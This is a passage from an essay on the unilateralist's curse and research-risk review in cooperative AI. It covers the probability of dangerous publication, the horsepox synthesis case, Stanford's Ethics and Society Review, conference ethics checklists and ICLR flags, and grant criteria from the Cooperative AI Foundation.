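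The foundation's advice is closest to sharing reasons, but a researcher who asks her own peers is usually not asking the other groups that could publish. Suppose each of the five groups asks two advisers who are as reliable as the group itself, then follows the majority of the three opinions. Each group's chance of a wrong approval falls from 20% to about 10%. But the five groups still decide separately, so the chance that at least one publishes the harmful method is 42%. With four advisers for each group, it is 26%.

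If all five groups followed the same panel of five advisers, the risk would fall to 6%, but a mistake by that panel would affect all of them. So it's worth asking at least one person who probably knows which other groups are close to the same result, since that person may hear from them too.

### When one person can say no

The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic person then decides and too many good projects fail. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose each of the five groups also has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe method harmful.

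| Rule | Harmful method gets out | Safe method stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group can publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 6% |
| Any one group can block publication | 0.03% | 67% |

A cautious researcher who asks three equally reliable colleagues about each project, and drops it if any of them objects, will give up 49% of her safe projects. Anyone who can block a project should therefore ask whether they would still object if everyone else were in favour, and should need a stronger reason than usual to block it.

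When a paper has several authors, any one of them can block its submission or describe its method at a conference. Giving each author a veto therefore makes official publication harder but does little to prevent leaks.

### Advisers who make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that people make mistakes independently, which is unlikely in a small field. Researchers who took the same course, depend on the same funder or learned about risk from the same few papers may all overlook the same danger.

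Suppose each of the five groups still has a 20% chance of wrongly approving the harmful method, but half of that chance comes from a shared blind spot. Then there is a 10% chance that the blind spot makes all five miss the danger. Otherwise, each group has an independent one-in-nine chance of missing it, which keeps its total at 20%.

| How much of the error they share | At least one wrongly approves | Majority wrongly approves |
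|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 6% |
| Half | 50% | 11% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because the groups no longer represent five separate chances of a mistake. But they also make voting less useful. With half the error shared, no number of similar advisers can bring the risk below 10%. The vote is still better than one group's opinion, which is consistent with research cited by Bostrom and colleagues that found majority voting can tolerate some correlation between votes.

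Unanimous approval is much less reassuring when the advisers think alike. Suppose safe and harmful methods are equally common, and each of five advisers judges a method correctly 80% of the time. If all five call a method safe and their errors are independent, the probability that it is safe is 99.9%. If half of each adviser's errors are shared by all five, for safe and harmful methods alike, the probability is only 83%.

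*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) discusses scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics challenged the work, the scientists tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviews by "researchers with closely aligned priorities". Armstrong thinks these methods suit ordinary research problems, but sees no reason to expect them to handle a small chance of disaster.

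Choosing only safety-oriented peers creates a different bias. Suppose an ordinary adviser approves 20% of harmful methods and rejects 20% of safe ones, while a very cautious adviser approves only 5% of harmful methods but rejects 50% of safe ones. As in the earlier example, a method has an 80% chance of being safe and doing 10 points of good. If it is harmful, it does either 30 or 300 points of harm. The researcher follows the majority of three independent advisers. The last two columns show the average value of the decision.

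| Panel | Approves a harmful method | Rejects a safe one | Value if harm is 30 | Value if harm is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary advisers | 10% | 10% | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Two ordinary, one cautious | 6% | 20% | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Three cautious advisers | 0.7% | 50% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

With these invented figures, the ordinary panel is best if the possible harm is below 80 points, and the cautious panel is best only above about 246. The advice to consult safety-oriented peers therefore makes sense for work that could do severe harm, such as a new way to make threats credible. For a study of whether existing models collude, the cautious panel would probably delay too much useful work.

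Cautious advisers may also be better at spotting dangers, which would improve both error rates. A researcher can't tell from a single opinion which kind of adviser she has. But if someone has objected to every project she has shown them, she learns little from their next objection.

### The horsepox synthesis

In 2016, a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta built an infectious horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) acknowledge that any method for assembling one of these viruses could also be used to assemble the other.

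Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesising horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues research that the field should leave alone. Even rare misjudgements add up in a large field. If each of 100 scientists had an independent 1% chance of deciding to do such work, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reports that Evans did consult people. In 2015, he disclosed to a World Health Organization (WHO) working group that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in making a pox virus. Before publication, his university's lawyers checked that the paper would be legal and consulted two Canadian government agencies. But the WHO's smallpox committee, on which Evans served, heard about the finished virus only in November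 2016, in a presentation added to the agenda at the last minute. By then, the committee could no longer advise on whether to make the virus. One member, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, called making it "a unilateral act".

The journal *PLOS One* also asked a panel whether publication was too risky. Its chair, Grant McFadden, was a pox virus expert who knew Evans well and saw the work as a modest advance on published methods. He and about six others discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They didn't ask any outside security experts, because they thought they had enough expertise themselves. Several people wrote to urge the journal not to publish, but one panel member didn't see these letters until a few days before publication and said they wouldn't have changed his opinion.

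Two leading journals had already rejected the paper, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), and NPR reports that at least one journal had noted biosecurity concerns. As with the five research groups, one decision to go ahead is enough, so a dangerous paper can still be published even if each editor is careful. If five journals each have a 20% chance of wrongly accepting such a paper, an author who tries them all has a 67% chance of success.

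Sharing information might have prevented the experiment. Evans had known since 2014 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a natural sample of horsepox. He told NPR that he hadn't pursued it because old restrictions on the sample might have made it harder to sell a vaccine based on it. The head of Tonix, the company that paid for the work, said he hadn't known the sample was available and wouldn't have wanted to make the virus from scratch if he had. Evans thought they had discussed it.

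The case fits the theory imperfectly because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, whereas Tonix stood to gain a voucher potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars if regulators approved its vaccine. Experts also disagree about whether the publication was a mistake. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the benefits didn't justify making smallpox easier to build. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds the case for the vaccine weak. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, by contrast, concludes that recreating smallpox would still take great skill and more development work, which rules out many of the people who might want to misuse the method. A better consultation might not have stopped the work, but Evans and Tonix could have heard these arguments while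 they still had a choice.

### How to consult

A researcher should ask peers for advice before the risky part of the work begins. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend trying to anticipate dangerous information before anyone does the experiment and considering how much it would help both good and bad actors. At that stage, peers can still suggest a safer version of the project. The researcher should also write down her own judgement before asking, so that she can later tell whether the advice changed it.

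Three or four advisers with different backgrounds are probably more useful than ten who work on the same problem. One should understand the method, and another should know how people misuse technology. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist and journal editor, told NPR that scientific expertise doesn't qualify an editor to judge the risk of misuse. At least one adviser should have a different funder and nothing to gain from the paper. It also helps to include someone whom a delay would hurt, such as a developer waiting for a defence, because otherwise nobody on the panel has a strong reason to notice the harm in saying no.

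Asking only specialists can bias the answer towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never developed the skills to carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea. If a researcher asks only people who work on opponent shaping whether a new shaping method is too dangerous, she leaves out everyone who avoided the subject because they thought it was too dangerous.

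Consulting peers about a sensitive method spreads knowledge of it. If each person who learns the method has a 2% chance of accidentally leaking it, telling three people creates about a 6% risk of a leak, and telling ten about 18%. Each of them could also decide to publish it, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Before revealing anything sensitive, the researcher should get her advisers to agree on who else may know and who will make the final decision.

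She can then reveal the work in stages and stop as soon as the advisers know enough. For the threat method, she might begin by asking about "a result on verifiable commitments" that could help both promises and threats, though even this may be an idea hazard. If the advisers need more, she can describe what the method achieves, under what conditions, and what it takes to use. Most advisers will never need to know how the method works. One technical adviser may need those details to judge whether it can be limited to promises, and can then tell the others the answer.

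Sometimes even that is too much to reveal. Bostrom and colleagues note that outsiders can't judge whether to release dangerous knowledge without receiving it, and by then it has already been shared. They suggest that people who have the knowledge imagine how outsiders would vote if they had it too. This is a poor substitute for a conversation, but it makes a researcher think about people whose interests differ from hers.

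The advisers should answer separately, in writing, before they talk to each other or hear the researcher's view. She can ask each adviser how likely the method is to do more harm than good, how bad the harm could be, and what evidence would change their mind. Next, she can circulate their reasons without names, let the advisers discuss them, and ask for a second answer. She can keep both sets of answers to see whether anyone changed their mind because of a new fact or merely moved towards the group.

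If the advisers disagree, the size of the split matters. Suppose safe and harmful methods are equally common, and the researcher and four advisers each independently judge a method correctly 80% of the time.

| Opinions that the method is safe | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% |
| 3 of 5 | 80% |
| 2 of 5 | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 1.5% |

If the five split three to two in favour, the researcher should be 80% confident that the method is safe, the same as if she had relied on her own opinion alone. In the earlier example, with 10 points of benefit and 30 of harm, 80% is only just enough to justify publishing. If she is the only one of the five who thinks the method is safe, the odds are about 64 to 1 that she is wrong. To justify publishing then, she would need to know something important that she hasn't been able to tell the others.

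If one adviser describes a specific way to misuse the method that the others hadn't thought of, the researcher should ask the others again before she relies on a four-to-one vote. If the advisers agree on the facts but differ on how much harm is acceptable, more testing won't settle the disagreement. She can look for a plan most of them accept, such as publishing the results without the code, or set a date to revisit the decision.

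Advisers who fail to persuade a researcher may be tempted to warn the public, which can make the problem worse. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, points out that media coverage of the horsepox work explained its implications and efficiently spread information that someone could use to cause harm. An adviser with serious concerns can first raise them privately with a body that has the authority to intervene, such as the researcher's institution.

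### Evidence on group judgement

No known study has examined whether consulting peers leads cooperative AI researchers to make better decisions. The foundation's course cites none, and Bostrom and colleagues' figures come from mathematical models. The closest evidence is from experiments in which people estimate facts.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some participants saw other people's answers between rounds. Their own answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

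In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the original individual answers. Averaging just four groups' answers was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual answers.

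The two results are compatible. In the first experiment, people saw each other's answers but not the reasons for them, so they could copy a number without learning why it might be right. In the second, people could explain their reasoning, and each small group worked separately. This supports collecting opinions separately and then discussing the reasons. A researcher with six advisers might also do better to split them into two separate groups than to hold one meeting. But the height of the Eiffel Tower is known, and nobody's career depends on the answer. It is much harder to judge whether a bargaining method will do more harm than good, and the advisers may never find out if they were right.

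History offers some evidence against deferring to peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now see as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Their hardest example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, though a vote that included the public might have gone the other way.

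Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have helped by counteracting that deference. Science now rewards originality and being first, so researchers are less likely to need this correction. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The Ellsberg case does show a danger for AI research, since a norm of deferring to peers would make it easier for companies to agree to suppress a finding that embarrassed them all.

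Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks the curse matters much less where institutions already catch mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, because later trials are designed to find such dangers. He thinks it matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of disaster, and he lists future AI under all three. A cooperative AI researcher who posts a method online has no equivalent of those later trials, so any check has to come before she posts it.

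## Risk review by funders, universities and conferences

A funder has more power than a colleague to make a researcher deal with a risk, because it can withhold money until she does. Funders also see a project before the work starts, when the plan is easy to change. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that people make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. Conferences also have power over researchers, whose careers depend on publication, but reviewers see the work when it is nearly finished.

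### Grants for cooperative AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* lists the questions that matter most in its decisions on grants:

- How important would the results be for society if the project succeeded?
- Can this team carry it out?
- Would very similar work happen soon without the grant?
- Might the project have harmful consequences, such as contributing to more dangerous systems, and are the applicants managing those risks appropriately?
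- Is the budget reasonable for the work?

The list doesn't weight its questions, so reviewers have to judge how much risk is acceptable in a promising project. The question about harm matters more when nobody else was about to do similar work, because nearly all of any harm the project causes is then due to the grant.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first send a pre-proposal of up to two pages. The foundation then invites a small number of them to write a full proposal, with internal and external reviewers helping it choose. These applicants get detailed feedback on both documents and can revise their plans before the final decision. A reviewer worried about a plan to release code can therefore ask for a change instead of rejecting the whole project.

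Applicants rejected at the first stage generally get no feedback. If they were rejected because of risk, they may never find out, and they could take the same plan to a funder that doesn't ask about risk.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also applies its regular grant criteria to its PhD fellowships, which pay some students up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. Staff review applications in two stages, with outside researchers where needed. Fellows can change their plans and keep the money as long as they still work on cooperative AI, which is sensible because few doctoral students write exactly the thesis they proposed. But a student could win a fellowship to measure collusion and then spend it on a method for exploiting simpler learners. The annual renewal of fellowships would be a natural time to ask about risk again.

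There are no known figures for how often the risk question has changed a project or sunk an application.

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation launched a larger funding call with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supported by Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The partners will give up to $10 million for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents, according to the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. One of the four research areas includes stress-testing the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment. That work could make promises between agents more reliable, but it could also show people how to break the protocols.

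The Cooperative AI Foundation's call *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations for judging proposals, including scientific quality, potential impact and whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway. No separate consideration covers harm the research itself might cause. This is weak evidence about what the funders will do, because the call's supporting documents may cover the subject and each funder can add its own conditions to an award. Schmidt Sciences also pays for large projects one year at a time, depending on progress, so it could ask about new risks before each payment. The partners expect to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

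### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Ethics boards at American universities protect the people who take part in studies. Under federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A simulation in which AI agents threaten each other has no human participants, so these boards would probably never review it.

In 2020, Stanford University set up a separate panel to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. Applicants for grants from Stanford's main AI institute had to add a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other countries. They also had to say how researchers in their field should address such risks and how their own project would follow those principles. Stanford added this second part because early applicants tended to name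 a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The institute first selected proposals on merit, then sent only those it wanted to fund to the panel. The panel's members came from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology. At least two of them read each proposal, one who knew its general field and one with a different perspective. They wrote comments and rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. It passed some proposals with comments only and asked the other applicants to respond. The institute released the money after this exchange. The panel could recommend refusing a grant, but the institute made the final decision.

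The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small proposals, panel members raised an issue that the applicants hadn't mentioned.

One small project aimed to detect stress at work with sensors. The applicants knew that employers or repressive governments could misuse the technology, but offered only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. It eventually accepted a plan to protect the data and a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. Those explanations may influence other researchers, but an employer could still copy the sensor without the privacy features.

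Another project used AI to analyse remote sensing images. Its applicants argued that authoritarian states could already build such models, so the project would add little risk. The panel commented that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, but let the project go ahead without requiring a reply.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, and 58% of those who answered said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects didn't answer. If the review influenced none of those 12, the share across all 35 would be about 38%.

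Sixteen researchers also gave interviews, and four of them named something specific they had changed. One had changed the project's main research question to focus on privacy. Six expected the review to shape their work but were too early in it to say how. Five thought it had changed nothing, and one said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the researchers' attitudes before the review, and that a few researchers had applied partly because the programme included it. Some of the review's apparent influence may therefore come from people who would have thought about the risks anyway.

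The review has since grown. Stanford HAI, the AI institute that took part in the first year, and members of the review team reported on more than 160 proposals in a letter to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). The risk of deliberate misuse arose in 61% of the institute's projects. In one of them, researchers wanted to build a tool to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that someone could use it to develop poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel pressed them to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, they concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel for help. The review team then began to develop its own framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

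This is probably the best evidence that such a review can do more than improve a proposal's wording. It also resembles the situation in cooperative AI, where a reviewer may easily see that a method could make threats credible but have no established safeguard to recommend.

### Conference statements and checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies, including ones led by Priyanka Nanayakkara and Carolyn Ashurst, which found that authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations. The conference replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021 and adopted ethics guidelines. That year it accepted several papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. It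 still has a checklist in 2026.

A checklist takes less effort than a statement, so it is easier to complete without thinking. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Authors had to answer 23 questions with yes, no or not applicable. One question was whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, and 53% of authors dismissed such risks. Among papers in the main conference, 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" were poor, often because they were very short or empty. About 6% of all checklists contained contradictions.

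Some authors who dismissed the risks may have been right, since a paper on a better way to split sentences into words probably has no risks worth discussing. But authors also have a reason to give whatever answer looks best. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful authors write better papers, but authors who hear of the result will still be tempted to tick "yes".

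Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethical concerns. To find out whether flagging changes the research, Nishi and colleagues studied ICLR, a major machine-learning conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews. They found 2,498 flagged papers from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared each one by hand with the original submission.

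| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly how they described the work | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last row included new safety tests, removal of information that identified people, and limits on access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from later versions. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

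The 17% could understate the flags' influence, because the study couldn't count projects that authors abandoned after a flag. Some flags may also have been mistaken, or concerned something the authors were already handling properly. But the figure could also overstate the flags' influence, since authors may have changed their methods for other reasons.

This 17% comes from reading ICLR papers, whereas the 58% at Stanford is the share of researchers who said that early review had influenced them, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In the Stanford interviews, four of 16 researchers (25%) could name a specific change, although several others had barely started. Early review probably works better, because a team can still choose different data or a different experiment, but the advantage may be much smaller than the gap between 17% and 58% suggests.

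Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences review research plans before authors submit full papers. They also want authors who resubmit work elsewhere to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence. The first proposal would be more useful for cooperative AI, since the method may already be online by the time a paper is resubmitted.

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) recounts that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, was already urging researchers in 2021 to consider the consequences of their work early in the research process.

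### A form that researchers can fill in

Researchers can also examine their own plans before anyone else sees them. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a form for people who work on AI safety, with seven questions to answer in writing and eight boxes to tick. The first eight of these 15 items cover how the work could make advanced AI safer and whether it is likely to have a lasting effect. The next six cover whether it also advances general capabilities, and the last is for other doubts.

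Suppose a researcher is planning a method that lets AI agents prove they will keep a commitment. Some of her answers might look like this:

| Question, in short | Why the form includes it | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What disaster could this research prevent? | To identify work that could save many lives | Two states' AI systems attack each other because neither can promise to hold back |
| Do the findings rest on strong assumptions or weak tests? | Fragile results are less likely to shape later systems | Yes, the method has worked only in simple games |
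| Does the approach conflict with profit or performance? | If so, developers may not use it unless regulations require it | No, companies would want it |
| How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | To check the balance between the two | It makes promises more reliable without improving reasoning |
| How could it speed up general capabilities or a catastrophe? | To make authors look for drawbacks in their own work | Agents could use it to make threats credible |
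| What else is uncertain? | To deal with loose ends | Whether anyone can limit the method to promises |

The answer about threats should worry the researcher most, but she could easily miss its importance. The form has four boxes for signs that a project advances general capabilities, such as reasoning or planning, and she could honestly leave them all empty. Cooperative AI researchers also need to weigh a skill's benefits against how much it helps coercion, so they should add their own questions about what happens if only one side has the skill and who could lose from an agreement between the agents that use it.

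Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe risk as an interaction between a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, which suggests three kinds of remedy. The researcher could reduce the hazard by looking for a version of her method that works only for promises, reduce exposure by limiting who can use the method, and reduce vulnerability by helping other agents resist threats.

Their own examples show that an author's answers depend heavily on what the author counts as part of the work. One example assesses a paper on adversarial training, which makes AI models harder to fool by training them on inputs designed to fool them. In their written answers, they mention that other research on adversarial training had improved language models, but they leave the boxes for general capabilities unticked, partly because those improvements weren't part of the paper. The inventor of a general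 opponent-shaping method could use the same reasoning to leave out everything other people might do with it.

### Silence and missing expertise

Applicants for funding have little reason to volunteer that their project could be dangerous. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), by Carina Prunkl and colleagues, makes this point about public funders whose criteria emphasise benefits to society. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants directly about harm, which is better, but they can still answer vaguely.

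Suppose an applicant with a risky project has a 15% chance of getting a grant if she describes the risk and how she will manage it. If she doesn't mention the risk, her chance is 20% if the reviewers miss it and 5% if they notice it. If they notice undisclosed risks with probability *p*, her chance without disclosure is 20 − 15*p* percent, so disclosing the risk improves her chance only if *p* is above one third.

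If describing a well-managed risk lowered her chance only to 19%, she would do better to be honest whenever *p* was above about 7%. A funder can therefore get more honest answers by checking more carefully, and also by being lenient with applicants who disclose risks and have a good plan for them. Stanford's panel did something like this in its first year, when it sent proposals back for improvement and eventually supported all of them.

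Funders can also check proposals whose applicants report no problems. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how staff or independent experts then reviewed the proposals in line for funding, generally including those that raised no obvious issue.

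Risk review works only if the reviewers know what to look for. The most common concern in Stanford's later reviews was bias, which arose in 80% of the AI institute's projects. A panel used to such projects might ask a cooperative AI researcher about biased data and miss that her method could help with extortion. Some Stanford researchers also complained that the panel raised issues without saying how serious they were. The foundation can choose reviewers who know the field better, but they may overlook the same risks as others in the field.

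Stanford pairs two kinds of reviewer, which is a reasonable approach. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) suggests that conferences or professional bodies recruit a pool of experts whom authors can consult. That would help small universities and independent researchers, who have no panel of their own.

Reviewers can also learn from the people whom research might harm. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that communities at risk from research should have the power to protect their interests when it is designed. A funder could ask a consumer group to comment on a study of pricing agents. It is much harder to find someone to speak for the future targets of a general method for making threats, since they could be almost anyone.

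Reviewers with more power could also stop valuable work. Most of the researchers interviewed at Stanford thought that the panel should be able to reject an especially harmful proposal, but some engineers worried that this power would keep people from studying important questions. This is a serious concern in cooperative AI, because researchers can't learn to detect coercion without studying how agents coerce. Reviewers can reduce the problem by asking for a safer experiment first and refusing a grant only if the applicants won't consider one.

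### Whether review reduces harm

A review can improve a proposal, and even change the research, without preventing any harm. No known study has compared the harm done by reviewed projects with that done by similar unreviewed ones. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious harm is probably rare and may appear years later, in a product built by someone else.

Suppose 1 in 100 AI projects would cause serious harm without a review, and that reviews would prevent half of these cases. Among 160 projects, roughly the number that Stanford had reviewed by 2024, the chance that none would cause serious harm would be 20% without reviews and 45% with them. Even if no project caused serious harm, that would therefore be weak evidence that the reviews had worked.

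Funders could learn more by studying decisions that researchers make often. For example, a funder could randomly assign some lower-risk proposals to a full review and the rest to a short form. Later, experts who didn't know which review each project had received could compare what the teams tested, released and withheld. The comparison wouldn't measure harm, but it would be better evidence of the review's influence than asking researchers whether it had influenced them.

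One argument for early review is that it takes little effort. At Stanford, applicants write about a page, and the exchange with the panel takes one to two weeks. If that occasionally stops a team from releasing a dangerous method, it could easily be worth the trouble. The argument is weaker for checklists that authors complete after the work is done, which also take little time but seem to have little effect.

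Funders can also review a project after it ends. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019) that review beforehand isn't enough, partly because some researchers treat it as a hurdle. In its first year, Stanford's team was arranging to ask for updates in researchers' annual grant reports. The Cooperative AI Foundation could ask former grant holders whether they kept their promises about releasing code, how other people have used their methods, and whether the reviewers had worried about the right things. The answers would help its reviewers judge the next proposal.
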